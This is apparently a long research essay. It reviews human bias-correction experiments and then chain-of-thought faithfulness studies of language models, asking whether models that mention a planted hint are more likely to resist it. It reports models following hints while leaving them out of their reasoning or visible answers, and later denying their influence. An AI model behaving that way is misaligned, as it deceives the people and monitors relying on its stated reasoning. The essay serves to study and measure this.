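That guess is central to Richard Petty and Duane Wegener's flexible correction model. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) lists the model's steps, which resemble Wilson and Brekke's conditions. People who notice a possible bias form a theory about its direction and size, then correct according to that theory. They therefore correct for the bias they believe they have, which may differ from their actual bias. They move their judgment away from a cue if they think it pulled the judgment towards it, and closer if they think it pushed the judgment away. Earlier work by Wegener and Petty found that people's theories often predicted the direction and size of their corrections.

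In numbers, the corrected rating is the uncued rating plus the true bias minus the believed bias. Suppose a person would rate somebody 5 on a 9-point scale without a cue. The cue raises the rating by 1, to 6, but the person believes it has raised it by 2 and so answers 4. The rating was 1 point too high and is now 1 point too low. If the cue had no effect at all, the same belief would take the rating from 5 to 3, creating a bias where there was none. The table keeps the believed bias at +2 and changes only the true one:

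| True bias | Rating before correction | Rating after correction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| +1 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| +2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| +3 | 8 | 6 | +1 |

Among people who share this belief, those whom the cue affected least overcorrect the most.

Petty and colleagues tested the model at Ohio State University with an obvious cue. Students read an interview with a speaker who had worked at the University of Michigan, a rival school. The speaker either praised Ohio State students at Michigan's expense or the reverse, then argued that seniors should have to pass comprehensive exams before graduating. Just before giving their opinion of the exams, some students read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

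The first experiment had 120 students. Those who did not get the instruction favored the exams more after reading the likable speaker than after reading the dislikable one, with average scores of 0.18 and −0.35 on a standardized scale. Among those who got the instruction, the averages were −0.07 for the likable speaker and 0.23 for the dislikable one. Petty and colleagues say the speaker's effect disappeared and slightly reversed. As in the reminder experiment, people corrected more for the negative influence than for the positive one. The instruction did not make them more sensitive to the quality of the arguments, which suggests that correcting for a bias differs from thinking harder about the question.

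The second experiment, with 56 students, included a situation close to the first row of the table. Some students had a reason to read carefully, because the exams might start the following year. Others read about a plan ten years away while memorizing a seven-digit number. Without the instruction, the distracted readers scored 12.14 after the likable speaker and 6.00 after the dislikable one, on a scale from −16 to 16. Careful readers scored 9.00 and 8.43, so the speaker hardly affected them. The instruction still changed opinions in both groups. Careful readers corrected for a bias they didn't have, and Petty and colleagues report that they ended up more persuaded by the speaker they disliked.

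This is the most direct evidence for the model's most surprising prediction, but it is limited. The experiment had eight groups of about seven students each. Averaged over careful and distracted readers, the instruction significantly raised scores after the dislikable speaker, from 7.21 to 11.64. It lowered scores after the likable speaker from 10.57 to 9.29, but that change was not significant. The researchers found no sign that the instruction affected careful and distracted readers differently, but with so few students they could easily have missed a difference.

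Partway through the data collection, Michigan beat Ohio State's previously undefeated football team, so the researchers analyzed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions said they tried less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker (4.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.5 before the game), and the instruction had no effect on them. They knew about the influence of their feelings and were apparently content to let it remain.

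### Contrast without correction

A contrast effect can occur without anyone correcting for a bias. *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (Brewer and Chapman, 2003) gives the example of a warm day that feels cool to someone who has just left a hot, stuffy bus. The person compares the day with the bus and need not suspect any bias. Moral judgments show the same effect. Marsh and Parducci (1978) had people rate 27 acts mixed in with 29 others, and the 27 seemed better when the others were very bad. Because the acts were mixed together, people could hardly have picked out the ones that were influencing them, so deliberate correction is an unlikely explanation.

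In Brewer and Chapman's study, 295 students rated how likely or how controllable various health hazards were. Extreme hazards pushed ratings of a moderate hazard in the opposite direction, but only when students rated both on the same dimension, and only for the first moderate hazard they rated. This suggests the effect depends on what is fresh in mind and relevant to the question.

Comparison could also explain the reminder experiment. Answering four questions about the tones may have made the words for "dishonorable" so vivid that Thomas seemed decent by comparison. Random assignment shows that the reminder caused the difference, but not how. Petty and colleagues' first experiment is clearer evidence for correction, because all the students rated the speaker shortly before giving their opinions, and only some then read a request to set aside their feelings about the speaker.

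### What happened when laboratories repeated the priming

People can correct for a real bias only if the priming words affect their judgment. The best test of whether they do concerns an experiment by Srull and Wyer (1979), who had people unscramble words into sentences and then judge a man, again called Donald, whose behavior was somewhat hostile. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10 than people who had unscrambled mostly neutral ones. The experiment divided its 96 participants among 24 combinations of conditions, four in each, and the published statistics may contain an error.

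McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment using a plan fixed in advance and vetted by Wyer. The 22 laboratories that recruited enough people had 5,610 participants in total. Hostile sentences raised ratings of the man, now renamed Ronald, by 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. They lowered ratings of a separate list of ambiguous behaviors by 0.08, which was not significantly different from zero. An earlier meta-analysis of published priming studies had found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with about 0.06 in the replication. The less precise studies in that meta-analysis tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals publish mainly positive results.

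Defenders of priming could object that the participants sat in lecture halls, where they may have paid less attention. They could also argue that if people who notice the connection shift away from the prime while everyone else shifts toward it, the two effects might cancel out. *Priming effect*, a psychology course page, quotes a New York University study that presents these opposite effects as an established finding, citing Lombardi and colleagues. The researchers then checked that their own participants were unaware of the connection.

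*A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) addressed both objections. Twenty-nine laboratories ran the experiment, nearly all of them in person under quieter conditions. They gave some participants the standard materials and others materials developed locally. The effects were 0.09 and about 0.05 standard deviations, neither significantly different from zero. Excluding participants who suspected the study's purpose left the effect with the standard materials at 0.07 and reduced it from 0.07 to 0.03 with the local ones. If they had been judging in the opposite direction and hiding an effect in everyone else, excluding them should have increased it.

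The researchers also asked participants how much the word task had influenced their ratings of the man. People who reported more influence showed a slightly weaker priming effect in both versions, but this could easily be due to chance. They reported this influence after judging him, and there was so little priming overall that awareness had almost nothing to reduce.

### Which claims survive

The replications are strong evidence against the claim that a few hostile sentences noticeably change how people judge a stranger. They are less direct evidence against the reminder experiment, which used different words and a different task. McCarthy and colleagues say their results become less informative as methods differ more from Srull and Wyer's. Neither replication reminded participants of the primes, so neither tested the reversal.

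Still, the reminder experiment now looks doubtful. Its test statistics imply that likeability ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the effect without a reminder was about 0.67 standard deviations, at least seven times as large as those in the replications. With groups of about 20, a difference had to exceed 1 point to be significant. An experiment of that size will usually miss a small effect, and will greatly exaggerate it when the result does reach significance. The reversal after the reminder has the same weakness, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.4 points.

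If the words barely affected anybody, the reminded students had almost nothing to correct. Their reversal could be due to chance, or they could have corrected for an influence they only imagined, as the flexible correction model allows. The failure to replicate assimilation undermines the explanation that people noticed a real influence and overcorrected, though it doesn't rule out contrast. The rule that unaware people assimilate and aware people contrast now rests on correlations with recall and a few small experiments.

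The idea that people correct for the bias they think they have is better supported, because it doesn't depend on subtle priming. Some of the evidence for overcorrection also includes the uncued comparison that the reminder experiment lacked. Strack and colleagues describe a simulated trial from 1980 in which some jurors saw incriminating evidence and then learned that it was invalid. These jurors judged the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. *Overcorrection* reports a similar result for job candidates. One candidate had two positive letters of recommendation, and another had two positive letters and a negative one that turned out to be irrelevant. People thought the second candidate was better, although the valid information about both was the same.

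Jurors told to disregard an illegally wiretapped confession, by contrast, corrected too little. Unlike invalid evidence, such a confession may well be true, so jurors have a reason to keep using it. The anchoring warnings fit the model in another way, because most people in those experiments said that the number had not affected their estimate and so would have seen little to correct. An accusation that turns out to be false is a much more obvious threat to a fair judgment, and people who want to be fair may overestimate how much it has swayed them.

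## Why do most hint experiments leave the question unanswered?

In the best-known experiments on language models, researchers plant a hint, select the responses that followed it, and count how many acknowledge it in their reasoning. This gives P(acknowledged given followed), but predicting resistance requires P(followed given acknowledged). By contrast, researchers who warned people about anchors, or reminded them of priming words, analyzed everyone's judgments, including those of people who resisted the influence.

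These two numbers can be very different. If 90% of drivers injured in crashes wore seat belts, belts could still be protective, because 99% of the uninjured drivers may have worn them too. Similarly, we can't tell what mentioning a hint predicts without also reading the traces of responses that did not follow it.

### Scoring only the responses that followed

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models difficult reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard and added biasing features to the prompts, such as worked examples whose answers formed a positional pattern. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me*, these features systematically influenced the answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5, not trained specifically to reason.

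Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Their six types of hint were somebody's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, grading code that revealed the expected answer, and an answer from an unauthorized source. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026.

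*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) reviews which responses 18 papers score. Pan and Pan note that Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs of runs in which adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% acknowledgment rate therefore covers only responses that followed the hint. If the model also acknowledged 25% of the hints it resisted, acknowledgment would not predict resistance. If it acknowledged 5% of them, acknowledgment would suggest that it had followed the hint, and if it acknowledged 60%, that it had resisted.

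The restriction makes sense because these researchers were studying faithfulness. If a hint changes an answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. If the hint didn't affect the answer, there was no such influence to report, so the researchers had no reason to score that response. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also scores only answers that switched to the hinted option.

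### How often an admission comes with a changed answer

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, came closer to the comparison needed here. They tested three early reasoning models with seven types of cue. When a Stanford professor's opinion had changed the answer, the models admitted its influence between 47% and 68% of the time, compared with at most 13% for models not trained to reason. Admissions were rarer for other cues. One cue was a black square that appeared next to the correct answer in each worked example and then next to one option in the real question. The reasoning models admitted following the square in 17% to 35% of the cases where it had changed their answer. They almost never admitted changing an answer because a user had objected and asked "Are you sure?"

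These figures would be unimpressive if models claimed to be influenced whether or not they were. Chua and Evans therefore also calculated precision, the share of admissions that came with a real switch to the cued answer, or P(followed given acknowledged). Combining precision with the other published rates also gives the share of responses that switched among those that did not admit influence. The last column shows this share for the professor's opinion, assuming that all the rates cover the same set of responses.

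| Model | Switched to the professor's answer | Admitted influence, among those that switched | Switched, among those that admitted influence | Switched, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 59% | 63% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6% | 68% | 24% | 2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 12% | 47% | 68% | 7% |

Responses that admitted influence had switched more often than the rest, by 56, 22 and 61 percentage points. But the scoring rule makes a large difference almost inevitable. Chua and Evans told their judge model to count a trace only if it clearly stated that the cue led to the final answer. A trace stating that the professor chose B but the model will choose A did not count. Nearly all the responses that resisted the cue therefore end up in the last column, whether or not they mentioned the professor.

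A fairer test takes only the responses that gave the professor's answer and checks whether those that admitted influence were more likely to have switched. The published switch rates imply that the professor's choice matched the model's original answer on about a quarter of the questions. If DeepSeek-R1 kept its answer on all of those, about 39 of every 100 responses gave the professor's answer, and 14 of the 39, or 36%, had switched. Among responses that admitted influence, 63% had switched. For QwQ the figures are 33% and 68%, but for Gemini they are 19% and 24%, so Gemini's admissions hardly helped to identify switches.

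Gemini's admissions were much more reliable when the cue was the black square, with a precision of 88%. This may be because a professor's opinion is more natural to cite than a black square in support of an answer the model would have given anyway. Chua and Evans suggest that models may treat some cues as more acceptable to mention than others.

Precision is the right kind of measure, but here it covers only the fourth grade of acknowledgment, admitting influence. It doesn't show how often a model resists a hint when its trace mentions the hint, calls it suspect or rejects it.

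### What Young's counts leave open

Young's experiments are much larger. *Lie to Me* contains 35,856 hinted runs from 12 open-weight models. Its hints changed answers to the hinted option in 20% of runs with the least susceptible model, MiniMax-M2.5, and 45% with the most susceptible, Qwen3.5-27B. When answers changed, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 40% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash and 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference.

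A second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), uses the same experiment to compare the trace with the answer that the user sees. Young took 10,506 responses that had followed the hint and searched both parts for words related to it. The words appeared in 87.8% of the traces but only 32.8% of the visible answers. In 5,820 responses they appeared only in the trace, and in 48 only in the visible answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the visible answers. Anyone who reads only the visible answers will therefore miss most references to the hint.

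Young points out that DeepSeek-R1 often referred to the professor openly and still followed the hint on 328 of 498 questions. This shows that mentioning a hint does not guarantee resistance, but neither this result nor the 87.8% figure shows whether mentioning it makes resistance more likely. Answering that would also require scoring the traces for the other 170 questions, which Young did not do.

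Bayes' rule shows exactly what is missing. With F for following the hint and A for acknowledging it,

P(F given A) = P(A given F) × P(F) ÷ [P(A given F) × P(F) + P(A given not F) × P(not F)].

In Young's counts, P(A given F) is 0.878 and P(F) is about 0.30, since 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses followed the hint. The counts do not include P(A given not F), the share of the other 24,500 or so traces that mention the hint. To illustrate, the table below combines Young's counts with three invented values for this share.

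| Assumed share of non-following traces that mention the hint | Following after a mention | Following without a mention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,222 of 32,497 (28%) | 1,284 of 2,509 (51%) | −23 points |
| 87.8% | 9,222 of 30,733 (30%) | 1,284 of 4,273 (30%) | 0 |
| 60% | 9,222 of 23,922 (39%) | 1,284 of 11,084 (12%) | +27 points |

In the first row, mentioning the hint predicts resistance, because responses that don't mention it follow it almost twice as often as those that do. The last row shows the opposite, with responses that mention the hint following it more than three times as often. The published figure of 87.8% is consistent with both rows because it doesn't show whether responses that resist the hint mention it more or less often than responses that follow it. The same is true of visible answers, where the rate to compare against is 32.8%.

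A model that disagrees with a hint may have to mention it to explain why, or it may solve the problem without referring to it. According to Young's summary, *Examining the Faithfulness of DeepSeek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Since the rate of mentions seems to vary this much, we can't assume that the unscored traces resemble the scored ones.

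The second paper's search terms add another uncertainty because, like Mehta's, they include ordinary words, such as "source" and "sequence", that can appear in a trace without referring to a hint. Such accidental matches would raise the apparent rate of mentions among both followers and non-followers, making a real difference between them harder to see.

Scoring the remaining traces with the judge from *Lie to Me* would not solve the problem. That judge does not count it as acknowledgment when a model mentions a hint only to dismiss it. Almost no response that resisted the hint could then count as acknowledging it, so acknowledgment would predict following the hint by definition.

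Comparing whole models doesn't answer the question either, because the models that mention hints more often aren't consistently more susceptible to them. Qwen3.5-27B, the most susceptible, mentioned hints in 99% of the traces that followed them. The rate was 94% for MiniMax-M2.5, the least susceptible, and only 60% for Seed-1.6-Flash, the second least. All three percentages also leave out the responses that resisted the hints.

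### Answers the model would have given anyway

Even a study that scores every trace can go wrong if, like Mehta's, it counts every answer that matches the hint as following the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) separate these cases in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They tested three small open-weight models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with a hint pointing to each option in turn. They call a response *motivated* if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, *resistant* if the model kept its original answer against the hint, and *aligned* if the hint matched the model's original answer and the model kept it.

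The trace may not show whether a response is motivated or aligned. In one example, Qwen3-8B chose A without a hint and B when the metadata pointed to B. Its trace argued for B without mentioning the metadata. A second model read the prompt, trace and answer and concluded that the hint had made no difference, but comparing the answer with the one from the unhinted run showed that it had.

Mirtaheri and Belkin almost had the data needed for our question. For two of their three hint types, they marked every trace containing the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", and they knew in which responses the model had resisted the hint. But they were studying influence that the model does not mention in its trace, so they removed the marked traces instead of comparing them with the rest.

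Counting aligned responses as following the hint could distort the comparison in either direction. If models tend to mention hints that agree with them, mentioning a hint will look more closely tied to following it than it is, and if they tend to leave such hints unmentioned, it will look less closely tied. Experimenters can guard against this by choosing the hint after the unhinted run and never letting it name the model's original answer, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* does.

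Even then, some switches have nothing to do with the hint. When Chua and Evans added the neutral words "Please answer this question:" to their prompts, the three reasoning models changed between 1% and 4% of their answers. This is small compared with the 19% of answers that DeepSeek-R1 changed when the professor's opinion disagreed with its own. But another cue, an answer inserted into the conversation as though the model had already given it, changed only 2% of Gemini's answers, and much of that could be noise.

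Repeated runs can show roughly how many answers the hint caused, but not which ones. In the earlier example with 40 hinted answers, suppose the hint caused exactly 30, and 20 of the 40 traces acknowledge it. At one extreme, all 20 acknowledgments belong to the 30 answers the hint caused, so 67% of those answers come with an acknowledgment. At the other, 10 of the 20 belong to answers the model would have given anyway, and the share is only 33%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives bounds of this kind and points out that the range may stay wide even with unlimited runs.

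*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses rates instead of labeling each answer. A monitor reads each trace and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. To get full marks, it must flag at least the share of cued answers that the cue is estimated to have caused. It loses marks for flagging runs without a cue, or runs in which the model saw the cue but gave a different answer. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. This scoring uses the responses that studies of followers leave out, but it measures how well the monitor works, not how often a response follows the cue after mentioning it.

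### Hard questions

Difficulty can make mentioning and following go together, because a model that can't solve a question has more reason both to consider a hint and to adopt it. In this invented example, mentioning the hint makes no difference on either easy or hard questions:

| Questions | Following after a mention | Following without a mention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
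| Hard | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The overall figures differ by 24 points only because most mentions come from hard questions. The same imbalance could even mask a benefit. If responses that mention the hint followed it 5 points less often on both easy and hard questions, the overall figures would still be 37% after a mention and 18% without one.

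The overall difference is still useful for prediction, but only on a similar mix of questions. The mix matters, since Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models resisted hints most on algebra problems and followed them much more often on common-sense questions.

The way researchers collect examples can also create a mismatch in difficulty. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), the hint-driven traces come from math problems that a model had gotten wrong. The experimenters suggested the correct answer and kept the responses in which the model switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. The comparison traces come from problems the model had solved unaided. For a Llama model, this produced 185 hint-driven traces and 428 comparison traces. *Two Regimes* notes that the two sets come from different problems, so a method that tells them apart may partly be detecting difficulty.

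Pan and Pan measured how much this kind of selection can matter in a related test. They gave models arithmetic problems with several linked steps, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the models reached the new correct answer. GLM-5.3, tested in August 2026, reached it on 50.7% of 1,000 problems. Scoring only the problems whose original version it had solved would have raised the result by 7.4 percentage points, to 58.1%.

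This is partly because the solved problems were easier. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the problems with one editable step and passed the test on 92% of them, compared with 42% and 32% for problems with seven steps. But the number of steps accounted for only 43% of the 7.4-point gap, and Pan and Pan could not explain the rest. The number of steps is a rough measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 did better on the test with eleven steps than with seven.

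Hint studies would have the same trouble if they adjusted for difficulty with a single measure. A stronger approach is to run each question many times with the same hint and compare the responses that mention the hint with those that don't. This holds the question's difficulty constant. It still wouldn't prove that the mention itself made a difference, because the model may get stuck in some runs and not in others.

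### The minimum a study must report

To answer the question, a study has to score every trace from a hinted prompt, whatever the model answered, and publish four counts: responses that mention the hint and follow it, mention it but don't follow it, follow it without mentioning it, and do neither. A few recent studies have done this. Experiments with numerical estimates need six counts, to separate resistance from overcorrection.

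To answer the question, a hint experiment must use a scoring rule that counts any mention of the hint. Running that rule on traces from unhinted prompts would show its false positive rate. The experiment also needs unhinted answers to the same questions, preferably several for each, and separate counts for questions where the hint named the model's usual answer. It should report results by question, or at least by how often the model solves the question without a hint.

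Most of this information already exists for Young's experiment. Young has published the raw outputs, including the traces that neither paper scored. Judging 10,276 traces with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $49, so judging the rest at the same rate would cost about $120. The judge would need new instructions, because the existing ones state that the model changed its answer to match the hint.

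## When a model mentions a cue unprompted, is it more likely to resist it?

Three studies from 2026 recorded both acknowledgment and outcome for every cued trial. None reports how often models followed the cue when they acknowledged it and when they didn't, but the published counts allow at least part of that comparison. The results differ between models and cues. In the study with the most usable data, models usually followed the cue more often when they mentioned it.

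### Arithmetic problems with very few failures

Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each of 500 arithmetic problems once without a cue and once with each of three cues, for 1,500 cued trials per model. The cues were a number on a sign, a friend's wrong answer, and a pair of off-topic sentences, such as one about cloudy weather and one about a neighbor with 12 bags in the garage. Both chat models were told to work step by step, so their reasoning was part of the visible response.

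The two models went from a right answer to a wrong one about equally often, in 1.3% of trials for GPT-4o and 1.2% for Claude. But GPT-4o acknowledged the cue in 13% of trials and Claude in 75%. One model can therefore acknowledge cues almost six times as often as another without being noticeably more robust. This is a difference between models, and it doesn't tell us whether either model did better in the trials where it acknowledged the cue. The published rates for each type of cue make it possible to work that out:

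| Cue | Model | Failures when acknowledged | Failures when not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic sentences | GPT-4o | 1 of 18 | 6 of 482 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 of 384 | 1 of 116 |
| Number on a sign | GPT-4o | 0 of 19 | 5 of 481 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 294 | 4 of 206 |
| Friend's wrong answer | GPT-4o | 3 of 158 | 4 of 342 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 447 | 3 of 53 |
| All cues | GPT-4o | 4 of 195 (2.1%) | 15 of 1,305 (1.1%) |
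| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 1,125 (0.9%) | 8 of 375 (2.1%) |

GPT-4o failed more often when it acknowledged the cue, and Claude failed less often, but neither difference is reliable. If acknowledgment were unrelated to failure, chance would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's about three times in ten, and one as large as Claude's about one time in ten. An experiment would need roughly 2,300 trials in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

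Claude's result also depends heavily on the trials with the friend's wrong answer, where only traces that rebut the friend count as acknowledging the cue. Without those trials, Claude failed at nearly the same rate whether it acknowledged the cue (8 of 678 trials, 1.2%) or not (5 of 322, 1.6%). With the off-topic sentences, seven of Claude's eight failures came in responses that had flagged the sentences as irrelevant. Those sentences don't point to any particular answer, so these failures don't strictly count as following the cue.

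Many of the failures may have had nothing to do with the cues. GPT-4o's accuracy was 96.3% without cues and 96.1% with them. Since 19 of its answers went from right to wrong, about 16 must have gone from wrong to right. For Claude, 18 answers went from right to wrong and about 10 went from wrong to right. Any change to a prompt can alter a few answers in both directions, and these cues had little effect beyond that. The models could solve the problems with simple arithmetic, so they rarely followed the cues, and there was littleَ variation in resistance for acknowledgment to predict.

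### Eleven models and seven types of hint

Mehta recorded many more failures. In December 2025, Mehta tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The models' developers have since released much stronger ones. Each of the 5,788 trials in the main experiment included a hint that named a wrong option. Mehta divided the trials almost equally among three instructions. The baseline instruction only asked the model to think step by step. The second added that researchers were monitoring its reasoning. The third ordered the model to check for hints and say whether it would follow them. After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it.

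A smaller experiment tried seven types of hint with the baseline instruction, using 110 trials for each:

| Hint type | What the prompt contained | Mentioned | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A textbook gives B | 71.8% | 40.9% |
| Expert | A domain expert marked B | 56.4% | 14.5% |
| Majority | 87% of respondents chose B | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| Sycophancy | A user who is usually correct believes B | 43.6% | 45.5% |
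| Metadata | A tag marks B as verified | 40.0% | 15.5% |
| System | A system message confirms B | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Confidence | A label gives B with high confidence | 36.4% | 11.8% |

Models mentioned authority hints most often and also followed them often. They mentioned expert hints nearly as often but followed them about a third as often. The correlation between the two columns is 0.42, which means little with only seven hint types. Some of the variation in the first column may come from Mehta's keyword list, since words such as "textbook" and "expert" are easier to match than others.

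Even a strong correlation would describe types of hint rather than individual responses. Of the 110 responses to authority hints, 79 mentioned the hint and 45 followed it, so between 14 and 45 responses did both. If 14 did both, models followed the hint in 18% of the responses that mentioned it and 100% of those that didn't. If 45 did both, models followed it in 57% of the responses that mentioned it and none of those that didn't.

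### An instruction that distorts the pooled counts

For the main experiment, Mehta published how many responses mentioned the hint and followed it, with all three instructions combined:

| | Followed the hint | Did not follow it | Share that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint | 899 | 1,881 | 32% |
| Did not mention it | 382 | 2,626 | 13% |

Following the hint was two and a half times as common in responses that mentioned it, but the table largely compares trials in which the model was told to look for hints with trials in which it wasn't. Of the 2,780 responses that mentioned the hint, 1,969 came from trials with this instruction. Every response in those trials mentioned the hint, so none of them appears in the second row. In a separate experiment, Mehta found that following was much more common with the instruction.

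Only 811 of the mentions were unprompted, and the published totals don't show how many of those responses followed the hint. Two assumptions show how much this matters:

| Assumption | Followed, ordered mentions | Followed, unprompted mentions | Followed, no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted mentions make no difference | 796 of 1,969 (40%) | 103 of 811 (13%) | 382 of 3,008 (13%) |
| The order makes no difference | 436 of 1,969 (22%) | 463 of 811 (57%) | 382 of 3,008 (13%) |

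Both rows fit the published totals. The first is more plausible, given the instruction's effect in the separate experiment, but the true values could easily lie between the two.

That separate experiment also gives some figures for the baseline instruction alone, but they leave the answer almost as open. Of about 220 baseline responses, 113 mentioned the hint and 65 followed it. In 11 cases, the model followed the hint without mentioning it and later confirmed that it had noticed it. If these were the only cases of following the hint silently, models followed it in 48% of the responses that mentioned it and 10% of those that didn't. But the 11 exclude any cases where the model followed the hint silently and later denied noticing it. In the main experiment, such denials outnumbered confirmations by 317 to 65. At that ratio, nearly all 65 baseline responses that followed the hint would have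 done so silently, which would reverse the result.

The 317 denials are puzzling because Mehta also reports that models confirmed noticing the hint in about 99% of trials with the baseline and monitoring instructions, which leaves only about 33 denials in total. The follow-up asked both whether the model had noticed the hint and whether the hint had influenced it, so perhaps in most of the 317 cases the model admitted seeing the hint but denied being influenced.

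According to Mehta, the records of all 9,154 trials in the study are public. Sorting the 1,908 baseline trials of the main experiment by whether the model mentioned the hint and which answer it gave would provide the missing comparison. This would have to be done separately for each model, because GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2% of its baseline trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. If the models that mention hints most also follow them most, pooling all 11 would make mentioning a hint seem to predict following it, even if it didn't within any one model.

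One of Mehta's examples shows why a model can resist a cue without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, with a tag marking "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. It explained gross domestic product, gave the right answer and never mentioned the tag. When asked later, it said it had noticed the tag and ignored it because it knew the answer. A model's account of its own earlier reasoning is weak evidence, but a model has little reason to discuss the cue when the question is this easy.

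### Medical questions with misleading additions

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) avoided both problems, because its cues often worked and its prompts didn't ask models to look for them. The study added one misleading sentence after the answer options of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option. In the other, it asserted the wrong answer, as in "The correct answer is D."

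They tested three models: GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 since replaced by newer versions; the open-weight gpt-oss-120b; and R1-14B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.4 chose the targeted wrong option 5% of the time with no cue, about 21% with the fabricated claim, and 49% with the bare answer. The other two models were more susceptible to both cues.

Linzmayer and Elhadad had a judge model decide whether each response to 1,153 of the questions mentioned the cue, including responses that resisted it. None of these cues named a source. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 samples. The researchers published how often each model didn't mention the cue, how many of those responses took the targeted option, and how many responses took it overall. Subtracting the responses that took the option without mentioning the cue from all those that took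 it gives the number that mentioned the cue and took the option.

With the bare answer, for example, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible responses did not mention the cue, and 61% of those chose the targeted option. That leaves about 150 responses that did mention it, of which roughly 120, or 80%, chose that option. The same calculation gives approximate figures for the other models:

| Cue | Model | Visible responses that mention it | Followed, after a mention | Followed, without a mention |
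|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | GPT-5.4 | 13% | 80% | 61% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 7% | over 95% | 72% |
| | R1-14B | 27% | 69% | 88% |
| Fabricated claim | GPT-5.4 | 48% | 42% | 2% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 85% | 15% |
| | R1-14B | 90% | 79% | 9% |

The differences for the fabricated claim are very large, but the scoring rule explains much of them. The judge counted any restatement of the claim, even if the model presented it as its own medical knowledge. A model that chooses an option because of a false claim will usually repeat the claim as its reason. Such a response shows where the answer came from, but it doesn't necessarily acknowledge that the claim was added to the question.

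The rule for the bare answer was stricter and suits the question better. A response had to refer to the suggestion itself, for example by stating that the prompt gives D as the answer. Just concluding that the answer is D did not count. Under this rule, GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b followed the suggestion more often when they mentioned it, while R1-14B followed it less often. Each model's difference is too large to be chance. R1-14B may tend to mention the suggestion when explaining why its answer differs, but Linzmayer and Elhadad did not test this.

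These figures describe what the user sees, not the reasoning trace. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's trace, but gpt-oss-120b's is open, and the model mentioned the cues far more often there. Only about 6% of its traces, or roughly 70, did not mention the bare answer. Across both kinds of cue, only 29 traces that did not mention the cue led to the targeted option. The model therefore followed the bare answer in at most 46% of the traces that did not mention it and in at least 76% of those that did.

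This is the most direct evidence so far, since it covers the reasoning trace, includes every trial and counts any reference to the suggestion. It indicates that the model is more likely to follow the suggestion when it mentions it, at least for this model and cue. Question difficulty could still explain the difference. If gpt-oss-120b ignores the suggestion when it can answer the question without it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did with GDP, the traces that don't mention it would come mostly from easy questions. Linzmayer and Elhadad ran each question only once with each cue, so they couldn't compare traces with and without a mention for the same question. They also counted every choice of the targeted option as following, although gpt-oss-120b chose that option on 8% of the full set of questions with no cue.

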